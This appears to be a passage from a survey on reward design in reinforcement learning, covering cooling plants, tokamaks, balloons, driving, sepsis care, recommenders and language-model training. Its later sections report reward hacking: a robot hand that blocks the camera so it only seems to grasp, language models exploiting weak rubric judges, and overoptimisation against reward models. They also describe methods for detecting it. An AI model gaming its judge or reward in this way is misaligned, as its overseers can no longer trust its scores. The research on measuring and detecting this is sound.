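On simulated robot tasks, language models can now do most of the reward coding and tuning that researchers used to do by hand. They can propose terms, fix errors and try dozens of weightings without supervision. But each method still needs a fitness function, an expert's choices or another model to determine which policy is better.

The BIRD results give some idea of how far a model can fill that role. ERA-U used only a vision-language model's ratings during its search, and it still ranked above all six published methods overall. On a scale from 0 to 1, human ratings differed from the benchmark scores by about 0.23 on average at every level of performance. The model's ratings were about as accurate as the human ones for poor policies, but their average error was about 0.42 for high-scoring policies. A search that relies on these ratings therefore gets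 less reliable guidance as its policies improve.

Some of the judge's errors came from the material it received. People who inspected the clips found camera angles that hid the outcome, so the researchers had to produce new videos. The inspection also turned up incorrect task descriptions. More searching would not have fixed either problem, because the search had no other information about what success looked like. The researchers recommend giving a model judge the measurements the task depends on, such as speed for a running robot. For the scratching robot, these would have to include the contact force, which is hard to see in a video.

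## Reinforcement learning in industry, driving, medicine and recommendation

When the objective is to save electricity, a power meter can score the result without cameras or human judges. Building cooling, plasma control and balloon navigation have little in common with games or chips, so they help show whether the success of reinforcement learning depends on the field or on the five conditions. Reinforcement learning has had measured successes in all three, and all three meet most of the conditions. Driving, medicine and recommendation meet fewer of them, for different reasons.

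### Cooling two buildings without a simulator

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials by Google, DeepMind and the equipment company Trane at two sites, a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site, a policy ran the chiller plant, which makes cold water for the air conditioning. Every five minutes, the policy received 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and which machines to run. The reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes.

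A plant uses the least energy when it is switched off, so this reward would be useless by itself. The designers imposed comfort and safety as constraints instead of including them in the reward, with 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on later measurements. They had found it very hard to get specific penalty values for breaking a limit. Building managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never needed to write all their rules in mathematical form.

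The program worked within these limits in four steps:

1. It generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that met the first 59 constraints.
2. Neural networks predicted the energy use and the 24 constrained measurements for each combination.
3. The program discarded any combination likely to break a limit, allowing for the networks' uncertainty.
4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, but sometimes tried a less certain one to learn more.

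If no safe choice remained, the building's ordinary controller took over.

The designers had no accurate simulator, and the plant produced only about 300 examples a day. They had less than a year of older records. These were a poor guide because the ordinary controller follows fixed rules and had rarely varied its settings, so the predictions of networks trained on them often didn't depend on the settings. The designers therefore favoured data that the policy had produced, and retrained the networks every day. They also checked the predictions against engineering knowledge, such as how energy use should change if the chilled water were half a degree warmer.

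To measure the savings, the researchers alternated daily between the policy and Trane's controller, excluded the two hours after each switch, and compared hours with similar weather and demand. Over three months, the policy used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned its controller beforehand, which made the comparison fairer. Some of the savings came from running the cooling towers harder, which used more energy but let the chillers work more efficiently.

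*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts this as evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but notes that it consists of two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. The survey doesn't count Google's better-known data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no public primary source rules out that it was a form of predictive control.

Stability was the weakest of the five conditions here. Chillers lose efficiency as dirt builds up, and sensors drift until somebody recalibrates them. Daily retraining helped the policy adapt to these changes, and the energy meter continued to measure the right thing. Most of the design work went into the constraints. Some were so tight at first that even the ordinary controller broke them, and the researchers had to revise them with Trane.

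### Shaping plasma in a tokamak

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold extremely hot gas, called plasma, for nuclear fusion research. Different plasma shapes have different advantages, but each new shape normally requires a lot of work from control engineers. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained policies to control the plasma's shape in the TCV tokamak in Switzerland. Each policy took readings from about 90 magnetic sensors and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

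The reward combined several targets, such as the plasma's current, position and outline. For each target, the program turned the error into a quality score between 0 and 1, then merged the scores with a formula that gives extra weight to the worst one. One such formula is the geometric mean. Suppose the current scores 0.9 and the outline 0.1. Their geometric mean is

√(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3

Raising the outline's score to 0.2 increases the mean to 0.42, but raising the current's score to 1.0 increases it only to 0.32. An ordinary average would reward both improvements equally, so a policy could neglect the outline as long as it controlled the current well.

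The reward also compensated for faults in the simulator and the hardware. The designers knew the simulator was inaccurate under certain conditions, so they ended the attempt with a large penalty whenever the plasma reached those conditions. In some experiments they discouraged coil currents close to zero, because the real power supplies can get stuck when a current changes direction.

Training used 5,000 copies of the simulator and usually took one to three days. The policy then ran on the real machine without further training. In the basic test, the typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes in current and 0.75 cm in shape, within the 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm that the researchers considered reasonable. Other policies produced more complicated shapes, including two separate plasmas held in the vessel at once for a fifth of a second. Degrave and colleagues say that conventional methods could probably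 have done this too, but with far more engineering work.

A loosely specified reward sometimes helped. When the researchers specified only the plasma's position and current, the policy produced a less elongated shape, which removed an instability that the reward didn't mention. Leaving the shape unspecified was harmless because any stable shape was acceptable. Other omissions could matter more, and the researchers acknowledge that nothing guarantees the policy will avoid a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma. A tokamak that can't tolerate certain disruptions would need a simpler backup controller or an automatic shut-off.

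### Balloons and a stronger opponent

Loon, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access. The balloons could not steer sideways, so they moved up or down to find a wind blowing in a useful direction. In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to keep a balloon near a target on the ground. The reward was 1 when the balloon was within 50 km of the target, and the designers limited the balloon's power use to the previous controller's average. Power mattered because the solar-charged battery also ran the communications equipment.

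The policy learned from tens of millions of simulated flight hours. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) reports that Loon then tested it above the Pacific for 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours. The policy stayed in range more often than the previous controller and used less power. Candido, Loon's chief technology officer, had helped to build the previous controller, which had taken years of hand tuning. AI Business gives average times in range of 55.1% for the policy and 40.5% for the previous controller, a difference of about three and a half hours a day. Loon adopted the policy for normal operations before the company closed in 2021.

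Counting time within a circle is close to the real objective, but it gives every point inside the circle the same value. Other researchers later found that agents rewarded this way sometimes flew along the edge, where a small change in the wind could carry them out. To prevent this, they used a reward that kept rising towards the centre.

Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* that researchers had mostly compared learned balloon policies with simple hand-written rules. They built a stronger competitor, a planner that needs no training. It uses a model of the balloon and a wind forecast to work out the best sequence of moves, carries out the first few, and then plans again. In simulation, with the same wind information, it kept the balloon in range up to 24% longer than Loon's policy, or 1.8 hours more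 a day.

Those two figures imply that Loon's policy was in range only about 31% of the time in that simulator, so the winds there seem to have been harder than those behind the 55.1% figure. The planner also needs more computing power during flight, and it hasn't beaten the policy on a real balloon. Even with a usable reward, reinforcement learning wasn't the best way to maximise it here or in chip placement, where simulated annealing often did better on the same proxy cost.

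### What a crash is worth in published driving rewards

A reward function for driving has to combine quantities that no single instrument can measure. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, by W. Bradley Knox and colleagues, lists eight: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone else. The paper also proposes eight checks for a reward function. Failing any of the first four shows a fault, while failing one of the other four is only a warning.

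| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver |
| Wrong order of preference | A drive that ends in a crash earns more than staying parked |
| Wrong tolerance for risk | The reward favours driving even when crashes are very frequent |
| Loopholes | A car earns progress rewards by going in circles |
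| Missing quantities | Nothing in the reward discourages harsh braking that upsets passengers |
| Double counting | Separate penalties for collisions and repairs both charge for the same dent |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer tunes the reward until one particular learner drives well |
| Incomplete description | A paper leaves out the discount factor or the length of a time step |

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers and found that at least 13 used shaping rewards. They studied ten of the papers more closely, and nine of those gave enough detail to calculate the reward value of a crash.

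Suppose a car earns a reward of 1 for each kilometre of a 10 km trip and loses a fixed amount if it crashes.

| Outcome | Return if a crash costs 3 | Return if a crash costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely | 10 | 10 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 |
| Crashes halfway | 2 | −45 |

With a penalty of 3, crashing halfway earns more than staying parked. Seven of the nine published reward functions had this fault.

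A penalty of 50 puts the outcomes in the right order, but the reward may still tolerate too much risk. To find out, the auditors calculated the probability p of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

0 = p × 10 + (1 − p) × (−45)

This gives p = 45/55, or 4.5 safe trips for every crash. The car also covers half a trip before each crash, so it travels (4.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 50 km per crash. In this simple example, the distance between crashes is always the crash penalty divided by the reward per kilometre. A designer who wanted at least 100,000 km between crashes would therefore need a penalty 100,000 times the reward for one kilometre.

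Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy would have been acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17, whose crash rate the auditors roughly estimated. The audit shows that researchers were often training policies on an objective that hardly anyone would accept, though one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, and the audit doesn't show that any car drove on a public road with such a reward.

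Designers have a practical reason to keep the crash penalty low. An untrained policy crashes constantly, so under a realistic penalty it may learn never to leave its parking space, like a robot that stands still when its torque penalty is too large. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that can already drive, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value during training. OpenAI Five's designers similarly raised its team-spirit weight during training.

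Better measurement could fix only some of these problems. California requires companies to report how often a safety driver takes over from the software, but a cautious safety driver takes over more often and may prevent crashes by doing so. Measuring distance per collision gives a scraped bumper the same weight as a serious injury. Even perfect data wouldn't settle how much passenger delay is acceptable to protect a cyclist. Driving therefore has trouble meeting the fifth condition as well as the first. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the right balance depends on the region, the weather and the type of road. The auditors suggest expressing every quantity in money, which would at least make the trade-offs visible.

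### Self-play on simulated roads

Recent research on driving has borrowed self-play from games. Copies of a policy drive among one another in a simulator, so training doesn't require recordings of human drivers. Gigaflow, a 2025 system, covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in ten days, according to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026). Gigaflow's designers varied the reward weights during training and gave them to the policy as an input, so a single policy learned many styles of driving. This postpones the choice of weights until after training, but somebody still has to make it before the car goes on the road.

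*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* trained policies under two rewards for 100 billion steps. The simpler reward covered only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road, and the other added comfort and staying in lane. The researchers counted the crashes each policy caused, both among cars trained by self-play and among cars following a standard formula for human traffic. More training did not close the gap in crashes between the two kinds of traffic. They regard Gigaflow's varied reward weights as a promising remedy because they expose the policy to many kinds of driver.

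*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) applied the same approach to a real city, training policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the researchers hope to deploy them. In purpose-built test scenes, the policies negotiated intersections without collisions and almost always turned from the correct lane. But they hacked the reward at the stop lines of traffic lights, ignored stop signs, and relied too much on other cars to cooperate. That reliance may not come from the reward, since a policy trained among copies of itself can get used to drivers who behave as it does. The researchers name scale, reward design and the car's limited view of its surroundings as the main challenges to address before a test in real traffic.

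Others have changed the reward to make driving more predictable for people. *SPACeR* (2025) adds a reward for driving that is likely under a model of human behaviour. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that this requires a separate reference model, and that a related method that imitates recorded drivers keeps the policy close to those recordings. *SHRED* (2026) trains without recordings and gives cars, pedestrians and cyclists their own rewards. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), policies trained in simulation also performed well on real-world observations after a small adjustment to their perception. Those were benchmark tests, so they don't show whether the reward would produce safe driving on a road.

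### Sepsis and a reward for survival

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In intensive care, doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they often disagree about doses and timing. The AI Clinician, published in 2018, learned a policy for both treatments from hospital records. Every four hours it recommended one of 25 dose combinations. It received a reward of +100 at the end if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died.

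Few people would object to patient survival as an objective, and hospitals record it reliably. But the reward is sparse, coming only once per patient after many decisions. Adding rewards for short-term signs such as better blood pressure is risky, because a drug can improve those signs without saving the patient.

Doctors and families also care about more than survival. In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning*, learned policies consistently recommended vasopressors for patients who were close to death. Clinicians had given the drugs in only about 40% of these cases, and even less often in the last ten hours. The researchers got similar results after changing the algorithm and training method in several ways. If doctors were holding back because further treatment would only prolong dying, a reward based only on survival would not account for that reason. But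 the doctors may have been giving up too early, and the policies' recommendations don't show which explanation is right.

Hospitals cannot let a policy learn by trying random doses on patients, because patients could die. Developers therefore train policies on past records and usually test them on past records too.

### Judging a policy on patients it never treated

Estimating how well a new policy would have done from decisions that somebody else made is called off-policy evaluation. One standard method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have chosen. Each patient's weight is a product over all the decisions in their treatment:

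weight = [π(a₁) / b(a₁)] × [π(a₂) / b(a₂)] × …

Here a₁ is the first treatment the patient received, π(a₁) is the probability that the new policy would have chosen it in the patient's condition, and b(a₁) is the probability that the doctors would have. Suppose the new policy always recommends one dose, and doctors choose that dose half the time. After ten decisions, only one patient in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 has received the recommended treatment throughout. That patient has a weight of 1,024, and the rest have a weight of zero. A database of 14,000 patients would contain only about 14 useful ones, and a single death among them would change the estimate considerably.

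Confounding is a different problem, and adding more patients doesn't solve it. It occurs when something affects both the treatment and the outcome. For example, there might be 1,000 very ill patients, half of whom will die, and 1,000 less ill patients, a tenth of whom will die. Doctors give 800 of the very ill patients and 200 of the less ill ones a drug that has no effect.

| | Patients | Deaths |
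|---|---|---|
| Received the drug | 1,000 | 400 + 20 = 420 |
| Did not receive it | 1,000 | 100 + 80 = 180 |

The useless drug seems to more than double the death rate. An analyst can correct for this if the records show how ill each patient was, but not if the doctors relied on something nobody wrote down, such as how a patient looked.

Both problems affect the main evidence for the AI Clinician, which was that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations. This pattern could also appear if patients who were easier to treat tended to receive those doses. In 2019 some of the system's developers and other researchers published guidelines for such work. The guidelines recommend checking whether the system had all the information that the doctors used, how many patients the evaluation is actually based on, and whether the policy would behave sensibly with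 future patients.

### The 2025 vasopressin study

A more recent and narrower study, OVISS, trained a policy to choose when to start vasopressin, usually a second-line drug for septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis. *Timing of vasopressin initiation and mortality in patients with septic shock* (Xu, Cai and Zheng, 2023) describes the best time to start it as uncertain. *ABC’S of AI*, a commentary for clinicians, reports that OVISS included more than 14,000 patients and projected an odds ratio for death of 0.81 if doctors had followed the policy (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). At that odds ratio, a 30% death rate would fall to about 26%.

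The confidence interval allows for chance, but not for confounding that the records don't reveal. A measure called the E-value gives an idea of how much hidden confounding would be enough to explain the result. When deaths are common, the square root of the odds ratio is roughly the risk ratio, here √0.81 = 0.9. The E-value is then

1/0.9 + √[(1/0.9) × (1/0.9 − 1)] ≈ 1.46

An unrecorded factor could therefore account for the whole benefit if, after the researchers' adjustments, it were still linked to both the treatment and survival by a risk ratio of 1.46 each. Links of that size aren't especially strong, and a doctor's unrecorded impression of how fast a patient is getting worse could plausibly be linked to both that strongly.

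Randomised trials of vasopressin are another reason for caution. *Vasopressin versus norepinephrine in septic shock* summarises two, VASST and VANISH, neither of which found an overall difference in mortality between vasopressin and norepinephrine, the usual first drug. These trials compared two drugs and didn't test a learned rule for when to start vasopressin, so they don't refute OVISS. But they make it harder to accept, without a trial, that timing alone brings a large benefit.

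Sepsis treatment fails the second and third conditions because each score is available only after the illness ends, and the fourth because a mistake may become apparent only when a patient dies. Recording more about each patient would reduce confounding. Measuring survival more precisely would hardly help, since it is already clear who survived. The missing information is what would have happened under another treatment, which a trial could provide by randomly assigning patients to start times that their doctors already consider acceptable.

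### Mobile health and noisy rewards

Health apps carry much less risk, so researchers can experiment with them directly. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses apps that decide several times a day whether to send a prompt, based on information such as heart rate or reported stress. The policy can try different choices and learn from how people respond. But prompts interrupt people, and users who receive too many unhelpful ones may delete the app.

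The real objective, better health, can take years to measure, so trial teams reward an outcome they can measure soon after each decision. In HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, the reward was based on the logarithm of the number of steps taken in the 30 minutes after each time the app could send a prompt. The logarithm keeps a few long walks from dominating the results, because going from 100 to 200 steps counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

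Even so, the signal is weak. Suppose a prompt adds an average of 30 steps to a half-hour count that has a standard deviation of 300. To detect the effect with the usual 80% probability, a trial would need around 3,100 decisions, half of them with a prompt. At five decisions a day, one person would take nearly two years to provide them. A hundred people could do so in about a week, but pooling their data works only if they respond in similar ways, and the app is personalised partly because people respond differently.

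Teams often simplify the problem by judging each prompt only on its immediate result, a set-up called a contextual bandit. This reduces noise, but the reward then omits the annoyance that builds up over several prompts. In Oralytics, a trial of messages about toothbrushing, the designers accounted for some of this annoyance by rewarding the quality of the next brushing session and subtracting a penalty for messaging someone who had recently received many messages or was already brushing well. The penalty is a form of shaping, since it is meant to represent later harm that the immediate reward misses.

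Gazi and colleagues add that people and technology can change a lot between trials, so a policy that worked for earlier users may not suit new ones. They recommend a repeated cycle in which the policy learns while in use, researchers analyse the data, and people revise the system before its next deployment. Mobile health therefore meets the fourth condition better than sepsis treatment does, because mistakes are usually mild and a team can correct them, but it meets the third and fifth less well. Better sensors would remove some of the noise, but not the ordinary variation in people's days.

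### Recommendation and the value of attention

A large video or shopping site has the data that a health trial lacks. It records an enormous number of responses every day and can test a new policy on a random sample of users within weeks. In 2019 Google researchers described a reinforcement learning system that chose YouTube videos from a catalogue of millions. It learned from logs of earlier systems' recommendations and people's responses, using probability ratios like those above to correct for the earlier systems' choices. In live tests, the researchers judged it by the time people spent watching.

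Watching time is easy to measure and available quickly, but it is a proxy for what users get out of the site. Someone may watch for three hours and wish they had stopped after one. On a real site, optimizing the reward can harm what it leaves out, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, without anyone noticing, because the logs don't record those effects.

Measuring for longer can correct part of the error. In 2015 Google researchers published a method for measuring how search ads change people's habits. They showed two groups of users different ads for a long period, then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what users had learned earlier. People who had seen worse ads had become less likely to click on ads, so short tests had overstated the value of showing more ads. Google used the findings to halve the number of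 ads in its mobile search results.

That work was about advertising, not reinforcement learning, but the same method could test whether a recommender's reward tracks its long-term effects. However, Google was measuring clicks, which don't show whether people are better off. A site can survey its users, but only some will answer, and their answers may differ from what they choose to watch. Recommendation therefore fails the first condition partly because of inadequate measurement, which a site could improve. It fails the fifth because users, advertisers, video makers and the company want different things. If a user wants to spend less time on a site that earns money from that time, better data can make the conflict clearer, but someone still has to decide whose objective the reward should represent.

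## Language models: rewards from checkable answers and from judges

Maths problems with known answers are easier to reward than recommendations because they don't involve conflicting interests. A program can check a language model's answer against the answer key in a fraction of a second, and hardly anyone will dispute the result. Similarly, a test suite can run code the model writes and check what it does. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it has become a standard way to improve a language model's reasoning.

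Most requests to language models have no answer key. For advice, explanations and essays, developers use a reward model or another language model to score each answer. Training on these scores can improve a model for a while, but with enough training the model learns to get higher scores instead of giving better answers.

### Why an answer key is enough

Here the language model is the policy. The state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the attempt ends when the answer is complete. The verifier then gives a single reward for the whole answer, which can be thousands of tokens long.

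That is a very sparse reward, like the one in Montezuma's Revenge. But a language model has already learned from a huge amount of text, including worked solutions, so some of its first attempts succeed. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, starts with a model that got 15.6% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high school students. If a model has a 15.6% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts.

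Preparing the checks still takes work. DeepSeek collected 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. Programs such as Lean can check proofs written in a formal language, so this was mainly a limit of DeepSeek's method.

The original tests for another collection of about 7,700 programming contest problems weren't public, so DeepSeek had a language model write programs that generated test cases. It threw out any test that a correct solution failed and, of the rest, kept those that incorrect solutions failed.

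### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero with two rewards of equal weight. The accuracy reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The model earned the format reward by putting its reasoning between two markers, separate from the answer. Neither reward depended on how the model reasoned.

The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the program calculated an advantage for each one:

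Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i. If all 16 answers have the right format and four are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. The method limits how much each update can change the model, and it penalises drifting from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

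If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The questions therefore have to be neither too easy nor too hard for the model, much like the terrain for the simulated ANYmal robots.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers. The model's reasoning also grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. Training had made the model check its work more, although DeepSeek didn't specifically reward this. The model could have learned the habit from its original training text, which contained a lot of mathematical reasoning, some of it written by OpenAI's models.

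R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek therefore trained the final model, R1, in several stages that included written examples and a reward for keeping to one language. In a test on a smaller model, the language reward slightly lowered coding performance. The last stage also used reward models for helpfulness and safety.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 before the last stage | Final R1 |
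|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 1,444 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended questions) | 24.7% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| ArenaHard (open-ended questions) | 53.6% | 75.6% | 92.3% |

The large gains on the last two tests suggest that reward models can help with open-ended questions. But both tests use a language model as the judge, and DeepSeek had trained its helpfulness reward on comparisons made with ArenaHard's judging format. Part of the gain may come from learning to write answers that such judges rate highly. Human votes give some independent support. A week after its release, R1 shared first place in a Chatbot Arena ranking, which is based on people's comparisons of anonymous answers and adjusts for length and formatting.

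According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek chose not to use reward models for the reasoning tasks because language models had learned to exploit them during large-scale training, and because retraining the reward models takes a lot of computation. All the training from R1-Zero to R1 cost about $294,000 at $2 per processor-hour, not counting the training of the original language model.

### Learning a reward from human comparisons

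Reward models were originally a way to train a policy on something that people can recognise but can't easily put into code. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was closer to the behaviour they wanted. A neural network then learned to give each clip a score that predicted those choices:

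probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores one point higher than B, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a two-point lead. The policy trained on these scores while people compared new clips of its behaviour, so the reward model kept learning. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do backflips without anyone having written a reward function for them.

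The method can reward only what people see. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. People judged these clips favourably because they couldn't tell how far the hand was from the object. OpenAI fixed this case by adding thick lines to the scene as a guide to depth. The people who rated the simulated care robot in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* made a similar mistake.

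With language models, people usually compare two written answers. A confident answer with a hidden mistake can mislead them just as a bad camera angle can, and a reward model may learn to favour long or neatly formatted answers. To guard against such problems when building its helpfulness reward, DeepSeek had another of its language models judge each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and discarded pairs without a clear winner. It also kept preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall, which left 66,000 pairs.

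### Too much training on a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a model optimises such a reward too far. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. They could then measure the gold reward throughout training, which would have been far too expensive with human judges.

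The smaller model's score kept going up, but the gold reward rose and then fell. When the researchers generated many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the change in gold reward followed a simple curve:

change in gold reward = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's usual answers. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The numbers α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold reward peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and returns to its starting value when d is 10. Reinforcement learning produced a slightly different curve, also with a peak.

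Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but didn't over-optimise more. A penalty for moving away from the original model had about the same effect as stopping early.

The gold reward in 2022 was itself a model, but DeepSeek later saw a similar pattern when training a real product. As R1's helpfulness reward rose, its performance on Codeforces problems fell. DeepSeek responded by using the helpfulness and safety rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. For tasks such as writing, *DeepSeek-R1* describes large-scale reinforcement learning as an open problem because nobody has a reliable reward.

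### Rubrics as a reward

Since 2025, many researchers have tried to make judgement more precise by breaking it into a checklist, called a rubric. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this for medical and scientific questions. For each question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote between seven and 20 criteria. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, then acted as the judge. In one version, it marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was

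reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all weights

Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a common mistake 0.9. Suppose a question about chest pain has one criterion of each kind. An answer that meets every criterion except the important one earns (1.0 + 0.3 + 0.9) / 2.9, or about 0.76. In another version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10. This version did best overall, possibly because fixed weights are hard to choose well.

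The researchers compared several rewards on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, no reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a score without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge compares the answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
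| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric written without a reference answer was barely better than giving the judge the reference answer itself. Much of the benefit therefore depends on already having a good answer to each question. Reference answers are cheaper than having doctors rate every attempt, but they don't exist for questions nobody can answer yet.

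GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main HealthBench evaluation, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes could have scored well on both. The researchers also tested science-trained models on GPQA, which has difficult multiple-choice science questions that can be scored without a judge's opinion. On GPQA, rubric training beat training on the judge's plain scores by 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. The GPQA gain is smaller, but it is better evidence that the model had learned something useful.

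Rubrics can also be added to checkable rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning steps in maths even when the final answer is right. It also cites work in which a mixture of checkable and rubric rewards did better than either alone.

### Checking the judge with other judges

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as a sum:

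judge's score = true quality + bias + random error

A judge's random errors tend to cancel out over many answers, but its biases don't. A judge that favours long answers, for example, rewards length every time, so a policy can raise its score by writing longer answers while their true quality stays the same or falls.

One way to detect this is to have a stronger model from another company grade the same answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps, using questions unlike those in training. A training judge that is always slightly too generous keeps the gap between the two scores about the same, so a growing gap suggests that the policy is exploiting the judge.

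Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran a more detailed check in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The team was from Scale AI, which also produced *Rubrics as Rewards*, and included that paper's lead author. They trained the same language model with either a weak or a strong judge, then had three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) re-mark its answers. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated what share, by weight, all three other models rejected.

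| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

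Before training, the judge agreed with the panel on about four in five criteria. By the end, it was wrong about most of the new credits, because the policy had moved towards answers that the judge misgraded. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

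These results fit the 2022 experiment well. A better judge helped, and policy size made little difference. In the medical runs with the weak judge, policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all showed the same rise in wrongly credited criteria.

The judges made three common types of mistake, in roughly equal numbers. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the right one. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in similar proportions.

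Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to decide when to stop training without using a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric requires. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score kept rising almost to the end, so it didn't show when to stop with the weak judge.

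### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

Even the strong judge could reward worse answers if the rubric left out something important. After the medical training with the strong judge, the three panel models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.

| Quality | Average change after training |
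|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics explain much of this pattern. About 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a particular fact or a safety warning, and less than 9% was on accuracy or things to avoid. Facts that belong in an answer are fairly easy to list, but it is nearly impossible to list every way the answer could be wrong or misleading. The policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were false. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts this kind of loss.

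The evidence is limited because each setting had only one training run and the panel consisted of language models, which may miss the same flaws as the training judges, though they agreed with human experts about as much as the experts agreed with one another. Model judges often favour long answers, but that bias can't explain the panel's preference for the original model, whose answers were shorter.

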